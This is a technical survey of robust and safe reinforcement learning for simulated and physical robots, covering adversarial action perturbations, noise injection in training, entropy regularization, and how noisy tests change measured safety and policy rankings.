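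Suppose the corridor is only two rows wide, α is 0.05, the penalty for a fall is 100, and the adversary starts by always moving forward. The agent takes the edge route. The adversary responds by stepping off the cliff from the edge cells. In the outer row it steps backwards, because a push towards the edge doesn't yet hurt an agent that walks there anyway. The agent then moves to the outer row. Standing on the edge now risks a fall, so the adversary starts pushing the agent there. The agent's best reply is still the outer row, and the procedure stops.

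Each round multiplies the error in the values by at most the discount factor γ. In a softer version, the adversary moves its policy only a fraction η of the way towards the new response, and the factor becomes 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.9, halving the error takes at most about 7 rounds with full steps and about 69 with η = 0.1. Tessler and colleagues expect the softer version to tolerate errors in the values better, which is important when neural networks estimate them.

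In the noisy model, the damage ā does depends on a, so the adversary's update becomes a small game in every state. Tessler and colleagues use the same training scheme here, but only as a heuristic, because their convergence proof doesn't cover the noisy model.

Their deep version extends DDPG, an algorithm with one network that outputs a continuous action (the actor) and another that estimates its value (the critic). Action-robust DDPG adds an adversary network, which learns to output the actions with the lowest estimated value. During training, the program executes the agent's action or the adversary's, or a blend of them in the noisy model, and stores the executed action with its result. In the probabilistic model, the critic learns towards the target

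r + γ[(1 − α)Q(s',a') + αQ(s',ā')],

where a' and ā' are the actions that the two networks output in the next state.

Q-learning on executed actions ignored the noise, but this target accounts for it by including what the adversary would do at the next step. The target leaves out interference with the current action, but this omission is harmless in the probabilistic model because the chance and effect of a replacement don't depend on which action the agent commands.

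### Results on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues tested both models in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They tuned the settings on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, trying α = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and 2 to 20 actor updates per adversary update. They trained each configuration five times and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes with body masses not used in training.

The probabilistic model did best on Hopper with α between 0.1 and 0.15, and did worse outside that range. The noisy model showed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could change its results drastically. Tessler and colleagues then used α = 0.1 for both models on the other robots. In most tasks, both earned more reward than ordinary DDPG, even without any perturbation. The adversary may help by making the agent explore, since the probabilistic model beat the baseline on Hopper even with no other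 exploration noise.

The probabilistic model failed on InvertedPendulum, where a cart must balance a pole. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance at all. In another experiment, giving the adversary more updates relative to the actor made the results worse, although in theory the order of the two players should not matter in the probabilistic model.

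They also tested whether the agent could learn from data collected without the adversary, while the updates still assumed one. This would be useful on real hardware, where letting an adversary act means carrying out bad actions on purpose. The noisy model kept most of its advantage, which suggests that its update works as a kind of regularization. The probabilistic model needed the adversary's actions in the data too.

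These results are all returns. Tessler and colleagues did not measure constraint violations, so the experiments show that the robots performed better, not that they were safer. A fall ends a Hopper episode early and lowers the return, but a higher return can also come from faster hopping. The tests with perturbed actions used random replacements instead of a trained adversary. They show that training against an adversary can help with random noise, but they don't show how the policies would cope with an attack.

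### Learning the probabilistic model with a guarantee

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give an algorithm, ARRLC, for the probabilistic model when the transition probabilities are unknown. ARRLC keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every action's value. The agent picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and the simulated adversary picks the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. With high probability, the policy's true robust value lies between the two estimates, so the gap between them limits how far the policy can be from the best one.

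It needs on the order of |S||A|H³/ε² training episodes for a small permitted error ε, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound for ordinary MDPs, so allowing for this kind of adversary requires almost no extra data. General algorithms for two-player games also work, but their bounds are larger by a factor of |A| or H².

Liu and colleagues trained with α = 0.2 on InvertedPendulum and on the cliff grid from Sutton and Barto. They then replaced actions with random ones or with a fixed one, which was a step down towards the cliff in the grid and a push of 0.5 newtons to the left on the pendulum. Overall, ARRLC earned much more reward than a similar algorithm without an adversary. The cliff grid favours cautious methods, because the route along the top row is only four moves longer than the route along the edge, while a fall carries a penalty of 100. Unnecessary caution therefore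 barely lowers the score. The tests again measure reward and don't count falls separately.

### Random and worst-case errors of the same size

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. They add an error to each motor command. Commands range from −1 to 1, and the error is at most 0.15 for Ant (a four-legged robot) and 0.2 for the other robots below. The policies in the table were trained without these errors.

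| Robot and algorithm (mean return) | No error | Random error | Random direction, full size | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 2964 | 2429 | 1876 | −114 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4324 | 4283 | 3992 | 1319 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3180 | 2916 | 2713 | 1473 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9745 | 8985 | 7661 | 2941 |

On Walker2d, random errors reduce the return by about 1%, while the strongest attack reduces it by about 70%. Error size explains only a small part of the difference, because full-size errors in random directions reduce the return by just 8%. Most of the damage comes from choosing the direction at each step with later steps in mind. Ant has eight motors, so random directions match the adversary's on one step in 256. They match on five given steps in a row about once in a trillion attempts, so a random test will practically never find such a sequence.

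Two policies can also rank differently under random errors and under attack. On Walker2d, a PPO policy trained with random errors scored slightly higher than plain PPO under random errors (4393 against 4283) but lower under the strongest attack (899 against 1319). The attack relies on learned value estimates, so the true worst-case scores may be even lower.

Nie and colleagues also propose a training method, OA-TD3, that needs no adversary network. One critic estimates each action's value in normal operation, and a second estimates it assuming that the worst permitted error will disturb every later action. The policy maximizes a weighted mixture of the two estimates. They compare OA-TD3 with plain TD3 and with adversarial training in the style of Tessler and colleagues.

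| Robot (return without errors / under the strongest attack) | TD3 | Tessler-style training | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, Tessler-style training helped against the strongest attack but somewhat reduced performance in normal operation. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it did worse than TD3 in both conditions, even though each figure is the better result of the two action-robust models. That looks like failed training rather than a tradeoff for robustness. These results don't necessarily contradict the gains that Tessler and colleagues reported, because they compared their method with DDPG. TD3 is an improved version of DDPG, so adversarial training could beat DDPG and still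 fall short of TD3.

OA-TD3 did better than both in every task, so robustness to attacks does not have to reduce normal performance. Training took longer, at 5.4 hours instead of 1.9 for the same number of steps on Walker2d. Nie and colleagues also report only returns.

### Does training against an adversary reduce violations?

Training against an adversary does not necessarily make a controller safe if the adversary attacks only the reward. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) compares two algorithms that train against an adversary. RH-UCRL maximizes the worst-case reward, while RHC-UCRL, the paper's own algorithm, also has to satisfy a safety constraint. The adversary disturbs the machine's state (its velocities and, in one task, its angle) instead of its actions.

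In CartPole, another pole-balancing task, the reward depends on keeping the pole up and the safety cost is the cart's distance from the centre. Both algorithms approached the maximum reward of 500. RHC-UCRL kept the total cost below the limit of 30, while RH-UCRL exceeded it after about 1,000 training episodes and stayed above it. Someone comparing only their returns would have missed this difference in safety. In Pendulum, where the cost is the number of steps on which the pendulum drops below a certain height, RH-UCRL earned more reward than RHC-UCRL but stayed above the cost limit throughout the evaluation.

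RHC-UCRL subtracts a large penalty from the reward only when a policy misses its safety requirement. If a policy is safe against every adversary, it never incurs the penalty, and the adversary can only lower the reward. If some adversary can make the policy unsafe, the penalty makes causing a violation the most damaging attack, so training exposes the weakness. This avoids the problem from the previous section that reward and safety can have different worst cases.

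Ganguly and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average violation per episode tends to zero as training continues. Safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones in this average. But the bound grows exponentially with episode length, so it is of little use for long tasks.

*TCRL* (2026) also measures safety costs, under attacks whose perturbations are linked from one step to the next. Its training method lowers the cost by a factor of up to 190.77 across four tasks, though a ratio this large may mainly reflect a final cost close to zero. There is still little direct evidence about violations when an adversary changes the actions themselves.

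### When the adversary is too strong

The main argument for training against an adversary is that random noise almost never produces the most harmful sequences of perturbations, so a learner trained with noise can't learn to handle them. The argument against it is that a strong adversary can make the task impossible or cause the agent to stop attempting it.

The probabilistic model limits how often the adversary acts but not how hard it pushes. In an extremely unstable system, a single full push in the wrong direction might be fatal. If so, and the adversary acts with probability α = 0.1 at each step, every policy survives 100 steps with probability at most 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Good and bad policies then fail almost equally early, so the learner gets little information about which are better. InvertedPendulum may be an example of such an impossible task.

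Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge to distinguish useful caution from harmful caution. Attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to take another route if there is one, but if the bridge is the only route, an attack that makes crossing impossible teaches the agent nothing. In one of their grids, where black cells end the episode with a penalty, standard robust planning with a large uncertainty set produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal altogether. Such a policy may have a very low violation rate even though it doesn't complete the task.

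They address this by adjusting the attack to each state. Under the attack, the best policy must still be able to get the worst-case value plus a chosen fraction f of the difference between the undisturbed and worst-case values. If a state is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, f = 0.6 means the best policy must still be able to get 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

This need not remove useful caution. The agent switches to a safer action roughly when that action's worst-case advantage exceeds f/(1 − f) times its disadvantage in normal operation. In the corridor with α = 0.05 and C = 100, the outer route is 2 steps worse without slips and about 35 better with them, so the agent would take it for any f up to about 95%. If a detour added many more steps and gave little protection, the agent would stop taking it at a much lower f.

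In Schott and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, policies trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly near that strength. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, and training with the adjusted attacks worked best, with f = 0.6. These attacks changed the robot's observations, and Schott and colleagues left attacks on the dynamics, the kind closest to perturbed actions, to later work.

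The case for using adversarial perturbations is stronger in testing than in training, because an overly strong attack can ruin a policy during training but only wastes some computer time when run against a finished policy in simulation. In training, the limit on perturbation size should be based on what the hardware or a plausible attacker could produce, and a designer should compare the resulting policy with an ordinary one when neither is perturbed.

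Random tests are also necessary. An exact robust solution would handle random noise within the same budget, but a trained network only approximates that solution. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), one driving policy's robustness to targeted perturbations carried over poorly to random noise in its observations. The noise sometimes shifted that policy's actions by more than 0.2, but it shifted those of the paper's proposed method by at most 0.15.

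## Does injecting noise during training make a controller safer?

Injecting noise during training can make a controller safer if the noise resembles what the machine will encounter in use, failures are penalized heavily enough, and the machine has room to recover. If any of these conditions is missing, the controller may remain as unsafe as before, or a robot may learn to avoid falling by standing still.

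Noise-injected training adds random perturbations to the actions while a policy is learning. Because they are random, the method needs no adversary network, and a few lines of code are often enough to implement it.

### What a learner gets from noise

An agent that trains without slips and walks the outer row of the corridor never stands in the edge row, so it never learns what to do there. With a slip probability of 0.05, it lands in the edge row roughly 500 times in 1,000 training episodes and practises stepping back, but it also falls about 26 times. In a simulator, those falls only waste computer time. An agent without this practice may respond to its first real slip with an arbitrary move.

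Noise also changes which command looks best. If the log records the commanded action, the learned value of a command is an average over the actions it might produce. This averaging lowers the value of commands aimed at a narrow band of good actions more than those aimed at a wide one. Suppose an executed action between 0.4 and 0.6 earns a reward of 10, one between −1 and 0 earns 8, and any other earns 0.

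| Standard deviation σ of the noise | Average reward, aiming at the middle of the narrow band | Average reward, aiming at the middle of the wide band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 7.9 |

The wide band becomes the better target once σ exceeds about 0.078, so a policy trained with σ = 0.1 aims for it. That policy earns 2 points less in calm conditions but still earns 7.9 if the real noise is twice as strong. A policy trained with σ = 0.05 aims for the narrow band and would earn only 3.9.

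### Exploration noise and execution noise

Learning agents already make random moves to explore, and designers usually switch this randomness off at deployment. Exploration can lead an agent to keep a margin from hazards, as it did for Sarsa on the cliff grid, but it is a poor substitute for execution noise.

An agent that controls its own randomness can reduce its risk near the edge by exploring less there. For example, a policy that draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution can learn a small spread for dangerous states and a large one elsewhere. The agent can't reduce execution noise, such as a slipping wheel, in this way, so it has to stay away from the edge instead.

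The two kinds of noise also differ in that motor noise continues after training and exploration noise does not. A margin learned from exploration noise needlessly reduces performance if the finished machine moves exactly as commanded. If its motors are noisy, the margin is useful, but it may disappear before deployment if the designer reduces exploration to zero in a simulator with perfect motors. Noise that will be present in deployment should therefore stay in the simulator until training ends.

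### Noise in demonstrations and simulators

Researchers have long injected noise in imitation learning. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, a program learns to copy the action an expert took in each state. An expert driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back, and each small error takes the program further from the states it learned from. Laskey and colleagues' 2017 method, DART, adds noise to the expert's actions during recording. As *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) explains, the demonstrations then cover the states that follow a perturbed action, and recent theory suggests that this can stop errors from compounding exponentially.

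Training with injected noise also requires choosing whether to record the commanded or the executed action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) compares recording the expert's clean action with recording the noisy one in experiments on two simulated robots. A program that learns from the noisy actions copies the swerves caused by the noise along with the expert's corrections. With enough data the swerves average out, but with little data some remain.

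In reinforcement learning, the most common approach is domain randomization, which trains a policy in many versions of a simulator with different masses, friction and motor strengths. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show that this amounts to a kind of execution noise. Changing the simulator's parameters has the same effect as keeping them fixed and using

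executed torque = commanded torque + g(s),

where g depends on which parameters changed and by how much. A leg that is heavier than expected accelerates less, just as if something had taken away part of its torque.

The timing of the randomization can also matter. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a project on humanoid robots that learn from human motion, the first policy on a physical Unitree G1 robot held its ankles too stiffly. The team responded by adding random bumps to the simulated ground, but only halfway through the teacher policy's training, so that the robot could first learn the style of the movement on flat ground.

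### Two tests on physical humanoids

*HiLo* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of this randomization with noise on the motors. In half of the simulated robots, every joint received a new random torque at each simulation step, up to 10% of the motor's maximum. In the other half, each joint received a random offset of up to 10% that stayed fixed for a whole episode. *HiLo* also delayed the commands by blending each one with the previous target in random proportions.

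The offset is probably the harder test. The simulation ran at 1,000 steps per second and the policy at 50, so 20 independent random torques acted between consecutive decisions. Their average has a standard deviation of about 1.3% of the maximum torque, compared with 5.8% for the offset, which does not average out.

The policy transferred to a physical GR1 robot, 1.65 metres tall, which walked and withstood pushes. Zhang and colleagues give no failure rates for these trials and didn't test a policy trained without noise on the hardware, so we can't tell from the trials how much the noise contributed. In simulation, a policy trained with a more complex randomization scheme withstood larger disturbances than theirs. They kept the noise at 10% because more noise would have made the robot's actions less smooth and harder for the motors to follow.

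Cha and colleagues compared methods on hardware, using TOCABI, a humanoid that weighs about 100 kg. They trained one set of policies with domain randomization, another with independent random forces and a randomized motor strength, and a third with their own method, in which a small neural network adds a torque of up to 50 newton metres to each joint. The network's weights are random and change only between episodes, so within an episode the same state always produces the same added torque, as it would with a sticky joint or a soft floor.

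On the laboratory floor, all three kinds of policy followed speed commands about equally well. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with domain randomization fell. Some of those trained with independent forces crossed the mat, while others failed or veered badly. All the policies trained with state-dependent torques succeeded.

A simulated test with the injected noise switched off gave a different ranking. It ran 2,048 robots per condition for 20 seconds each, with sensor noise and pushes still present.

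| Training method | Failed episodes, physics varied as in the domain randomization | Failed episodes, physics varied more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Independent random forces | 17.7% | 22.1% |
| State-dependent torques | 0.3% | 1.6% |

Policies trained with independent forces failed about three times as often as those trained with domain randomization in the narrower test. Cha and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training, where forces disturbed some robots, and testing, where they disturbed none. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own method also disturbed only half the robots in training. The domain-randomized policies had the advantage of training on the same variations in physics that the narrower test used, but the policies trained with state-dependent torques did best without that advantage. The kind of noise is a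 more likely cause. Independent pushes partly cancel out, but a state-dependent push, like most modelling errors, persists while the robot stays in similar states.

### Rewarding a policy for keeping its options open

All of these methods disturb the policy from outside. *Viability of Future Actions*, by Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, studies a way of getting a similar effect from the policy's own randomness. In entropy-regularized learning, the agent maximises

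E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + τ H(π(·|s_t)) ) ], with H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s).

The entropy H measures how random the policy is in a state. It is 0 if the policy always picks the same action, and its maximum, ln n, if the policy chooses among n actions with equal probability. The temperature τ sets how much reward the agent will give up for more randomness. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, optimizes this objective, and its users mostly value the entropy bonus for helping the agent explore.

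The entropy bonus also lowers the value of states near danger. An action is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. A safe policy chooses only among viable actions, so its entropy in any state is at most the logarithm of their number. On a grid with four moves, the limit is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the open and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 beside a cliff, so an agent beside the cliff earns a smaller bonus. Because the objective includes future bonuses, cells that tend to lead to the cliff also lose some value, and they lose less the farther they are from it.

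In the optimal policy, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(q(s,a)/τ). With deterministic dynamics, the value q satisfies

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γτ ln Σ exp(q(s',b)/τ),

where the sum covers the actions b available in the next state s'. The logarithm acts as a count of the available actions in which better actions weigh more. Suppose the best move in each cell is worth 2 more than every alternative. Losing one of three alternatives to the cliff then lowers the cell's value by almost nothing at τ = 0.1, by 0.10 at τ = 1 and by 0.97 at τ = 4. Over ten cells beside a cliff, the loss is roughly 1.0 at τ = 1, which doesn't justify a detour of two extra steps, and 9.7 at τ = 4, which does.

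The agent can learn this margin without falling. In one version of Massiani and colleagues' cliff grid, a fence removes the moves that lead over the edge. The most probable route still shifts farther from the cliff as τ rises, and takes longer to reach the goal.

The sum of the policy's future entropies accounts for the fact that a viable action can still lead to a state with few viable actions left. Counting only the viable actions in the current state would miss this. A policy that favors states where most actions are viable should probably also tolerate execution noise, since a random replacement is less likely to be fatal there. Massiani and colleagues prove that the total entropy never decreases as τ rises, but they rely on experiments, not proof, for the claim that failures under noise become rarer.

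### Tests on a pendulum and a hopping robot

Massiani and colleagues trained SAC policies on two simulated tasks at fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, with no external noise on the actions. They trained 25 policies at each temperature and tested each for 100 episodes. During testing, they took the policy's most probable action and added uniform noise between −ε and ε to it.

The pendulum starts upright and must not tip more than 90 degrees, but the reward favors an angle of 40 degrees, where the motor is too weak to hold it. Every policy tilts the pendulum towards that angle, but policies trained at higher temperatures tilt it less. Hopper earns reward for moving forward and fails if it leaves a set of healthy postures.

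| Temperature τ in training | Pendulum: no noise | Pendulum: ε = half the command limit | Pendulum: ε = the full limit | Hopper: no noise | Hopper: ε = half the command limit | Hopper: ε = the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 84% | 100% | 7% | 69% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 46% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 0% | 8% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 39% | 11% | 17% | 52% |

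(The figures are the share of test episodes with a violation.)

A higher temperature greatly reduced violations under noise, especially on the pendulum. The pendulum never failed at any of these temperatures without noise, so a noise-free test would not have shown the difference.

The benefit was less consistent on Hopper. Without noise, the robot failed in 11% of episodes at τ = 1.0 and in none at τ = 0.8. The results also varied widely between training runs, which Massiani and colleagues attribute to some runs settling on poor solutions.

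Caution lowered the return on both tasks. As τ rose, Hopper's gait slowed, and at high temperatures some policies stood still and collected only the reward for staying healthy. The violation rates include these policies, so part of the improvement comes from policies that had stopped doing the task. Similarly, when the agent on the cliff grid maximised entropy alone and started on the left, it headed for the top-left corner instead of the goal.

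Eysenbach and Levine had proved in 2022 that entropy-regularized policies are robust to some changes in the dynamics and the reward. Massiani and colleagues point out that this result concerns the return and does not directly establish whether the policy satisfies its constraints. If a safe episode has a return of 1,000 and a fall reduces that by 50, a policy can fall once in every episode and still meet a guaranteed return of 950.

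### When the entropy bonus outweighs the penalty

A learner usually doesn't know in advance which actions are viable, so the designer penalizes failure instead of restricting the policy to viable actions. The penalty competes with the entropy bonus. If stepping off the cliff is worth 20 less than the best move, its probability relative to that move is exp(−20/τ), where τ is the temperature. This ratio is about 0.005% at τ = 2 and 13.5% at τ = 10. Raising the temperature while the penalty stays fixed therefore eventually makes the policy less safe, as Massiani and colleagues found on the grid.

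They prove that for any temperature, a large enough penalty brings the probability of each unviable action as close to zero as the designer likes. No finite penalty makes it exactly zero, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. But once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action is always viable. A machine that always takes the most probable action can therefore be safe when there is no noise, even though the random policy behind it is not.

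The required penalty can be very large. If the learner receives it only at the moment of failure, the minimum penalty grows exponentially with the number of steps the machine can keep running after failure becomes unavoidable, because discounting shrinks the penalty at every step.

Whether an episode continues after a failure also matters. In the grid without a fence, an agent that goes over the cliff stays there and keeps collecting the full entropy bonus. Pendulum and Hopper episodes end at a failure, so the agent loses all its later bonuses, and this loss acts as an added penalty that grows with τ. This may be one reason a fixed penalty worked at most temperatures in those tests. In a task that continues after failures, a designer using the method would have to raise the penalty along with the temperature.

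If the finished policy has to withstand noise, Massiani and colleagues also advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature as training proceeds. Lowering it removes the margin, much as reducing exploration to zero did for Sarsa.

### Falls while the robot is learning

In some experiments, more noise in training meant more falls. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) study robots that learn with a recovery controller, which takes over and tries to bring the robot back when it leaves a safe region around its upright posture. They retrained their method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with Gaussian noise on every action, including those of the recovery controller.

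| Standard deviation of the action noise | Reward (mean ± standard deviation) | Falls in the whole training run (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4609 ± 1062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1863 ± 542 | 1659 ± 1807 |

Each row averages ten training runs. The runs vary so much that the difference between 164 and 182 falls is far too small to matter. Even the rise to 388 falls is less than twice its standard error, although reward clearly dropped at that noise level. At a noise level of 0.20, the noise was about as large as the recovery controller's actions, and learning collapsed.

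These falls happened during training, under noise and with the recovery controller active. They show that noise makes learning more dangerous, which matters a great deal if the robot learns on real hardware, but not that the finished policy is less safe. Testing that would require comparing policies trained with and without noise under the same conditions. The counts also depend heavily on the size of the safe region. With the narrower region used in the main experiments, the same method without noise averaged about 15 falls, less than a tenth of the 164 in this test.

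Gu and colleagues added noise in both training and testing. In their Walker2d task, a simulated two-legged robot had to satisfy a safety constraint while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 disturbed its actions. The performance of CRPO, the constrained algorithm that RRPO builds on, dropped quickly. PCRPO, a later relative, performed better with the disturbance than without it. Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable amount of noise in training may improve learning.

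PCRPO's improvement is notable because the version trained with noise was also tested with noise. But Gu and colleagues report it as better overall performance, which may not mean fewer violations. The opposite results for CRPO and PCRPO suggest that the benefit of training noise depends on the algorithm as well as the task. When Gu and colleagues disturbed the robot's observations instead, both algorithms earned less reward.

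Their tests of PPO on HalfCheetah give more direct support for training with noise. Reward fell as the noise on actions or observations increased, and fell faster when the noise was present only during testing. The tests did not measure safety.

### Choosing the noise and the penalty

The corridor shows how the amount of noise and the size of the penalty interact. Suppose an agent learns the best policy for the slip probability it trains with, then runs with a slip probability of 0.05.

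| Slip probability in training | Episodes with a fall in deployment, if trained with a fall penalty of 10 | Episodes with a fall in deployment, if trained with a fall penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| 0.01 | 40.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 40.1% | 2.6% |

With the small penalty, the detour is worthwhile only for slip probabilities between about 0.02 and 0.33, so the agent takes the edge route when there is less or more noise than that. With the large penalty, the agent takes the detour at any of the three noise levels. A designer who is unsure of the real noise level can therefore gain more from setting a realistic penalty than from fine-tuning the noise. No penalty helps when training has no slips, because the agent never falls and the penalty never applies.

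Training with noise doesn't prevent falls if the controller has no safer option to learn. In a corridor with only the edge row, an agent facing a slip probability of 0.05 falls in 40.1% of episodes, whatever noise it trained with. If the agent can give up for a penalty of 30 steps, and the penalty for a fall is 100, the best policy under that noise is to stay at the start. The agent then avoids falling but doesn't reach the goal, like the robots that learned to stand still.

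Recoveries must also succeed for the practice to help. Daneshmand and colleagues' recovery controller often failed on the Ant task, and their method trained the policy to copy the controller's actions only from successful recoveries. The policy fell 90 times in the evaluation with the recovery controller switched off, compared with 939 times for ordinary PPO. On the Walker2d task, recovery controllers that were too weak led to about three times as many falls during training as having none.

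The pattern of the training noise also has to match the pattern in deployment. An agent trained with independent slips takes the outer row, which doesn't help against a lasting fault. Preparing a controller for lasting faults requires training episodes in which the disturbance persists. Zhang and colleagues do this with offsets, and Cha and colleagues do it with random networks. The controller also needs some memory to tell a lasting fault from a single slip.

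## How does noise in the test change the measured safety?

Adding noise to a test changes a finished policy's score but not the policy itself. The changed score can lead the designer to deploy a different policy. A noisy test can lead to a more cautious machine, but only if the designer has a cautious policy to choose from and scores the candidates in a way that favours it.

### Choosing a policy by its test score

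Suppose a designer tests two policies for the corridor, one that follows the edge row and one that follows the outer row, and keeps the one with the lower average penalty. Without slips, the edge policy is better, with an average penalty of 10 compared with 12 for the outer policy. With a slip probability of 0.05 and a fall penalty of 100, the outer policy is better, with an average of about 15 compared with 50, and twenty episodes per policy are almost always enough to show this. With a slip probability of 0.01 and a fall penalty of 10, the edge policy is better again, with an average of about 11 compared with 12. If both candidates follow the edge row, the designer can't choose the outer row, whatever the test.

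Choosing a policy by its test score also makes it look safer than it is. Designers often save many versions of a policy during training and keep the one with the best score. Suppose 20 versions each fail in 5% of episodes, and each is tested for 50 episodes. There is about an 80% chance that at least one version has no failures in its test and so looks perfect. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on how to test game-playing programs, calls the best score during training a biased estimate for this reason and recommends a second, independent test of the chosen version.

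### Four combinations of training and testing

Since a designer can add noise to the training, the test, both or neither, there are four possible experiments. In the corridor, with a slip probability of 0.05 and a fall penalty of 100, they give these results:

| | Test without slips | Test with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without slips (takes the edge route) | 0% of episodes with a fall, average penalty 10 | 40.1%, average penalty 50 |
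| Trained with slips (takes the outer route) | 0%, average penalty 12 | 2.6%, average penalty 15 |

Each row shows how much the noise harms one fixed policy, and each column shows what the training noise achieved, because both policies face the same conditions. In the left column, training with slips appears only to have added two steps, but the right column shows its benefit.

It is misleading to compare a policy trained and tested without noise to one trained and tested with it. Here the share of episodes with a fall rises from 0% to 2.6%. This makes training with slips look less safe, even though it prevented most of the falls. The fall counts that Daneshmand and colleagues report at each noise level have the same problem, because they retrained the policy each time.

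Many experiments fill in only part of the table. The pendulum and Hopper tests in *Viability of Future Actions* cover the top row, since they train without external noise and evaluate at several noise levels. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) covers all four cells for language-model agents and finds that training with noise helped in both noisy and noise-free tests.

Training with the same noise as the test does not always give the best score. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 60 variants of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, many of which added random noise to the game's transition probabilities. One group of agents trained on the noisy game and another on the original, and both then played the noisy one. In several cases, the agents trained on the original game scored higher.

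Bono and colleagues link this to exploration. Agents trained without noise did as well or better when both groups had tried mostly the same actions in the same states, while agents trained with noise tended to do better when the groups had explored differently. In the main experiments, the agents used simple tables of values and trained for only 1,000 episodes, so the result probably reflects how quickly an agent learns more than how good the best possible policy is. Unlike a slip into a neighbouring cell, the noise could also move the game into states that no legal move leads to. The scores measure reward, so they don't show whether the agents trained without noise were safer.

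### Sticky actions in Atari games

Atari games were an early example of how noise-free tests can mislead researchers. In the standard emulator, the same sequence of moves always leads to the same result, so a program can score well by memorizing moves without looking at the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* shows this with a program called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried and repeats the best one. In the game Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909, while DQN, a deep Q-learning program that reacts to the screen, scored 3,501.

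The paper then introduces sticky actions: at every time step, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the new command and repeats the last action it executed. With sticky actions, the Brute's score in Asterix fell to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's stayed almost the same (673 and 687). The ranking of the two programs reversed in both games.

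Sticky actions became common in Atari research, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used them in all its experiments. However, the drop in the Asterix scores combines the effects of noise on learning and on play, because each program was scored under the same conditions it learned in. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which the 2017 paper reproduces, separates these effects. Across 61 games, agents that had memorized their moves did much worse under mild randomness. Agents trained with random perturbations did worse than the memorizers in the deterministic games but coped better with several kinds of noise.

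Sticky actions are a good test for memorization but can be a poor one for safety. An agent that walks along the corridor's edge commands "forward" on every move, so a repeated action is also "forward", and the agent never falls. A tester would therefore find the edge route perfectly safe at any stickiness. The paper gives the example of Q\*bert, a game in which one wrong jump takes the player off a pyramid. With sticky actions, a careful player can send a "do nothing" command before landing near the edge, and the earlier jump will probably not repeat, but this precaution doesn't protect the player when moves are replaced at random.

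### Rankings that depend on the disturbance

Safety rankings can also change with the kind of disturbance in the test. In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several constrained algorithms on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold a position (Stab) or follow a path (Track) while staying within a height range. The table gives the average risk, which they define as the proportion of constraint violations. They probably mean the share of time steps with a violation, but they don't say so. Each figure comes from ten training runs with ten episodes each.

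| Algorithm | Track: observation noise | Track: action disturbance | Stab: observation noise | Stab: action disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| CUP | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| CPPO | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| RAMU | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Fuz-CUP | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

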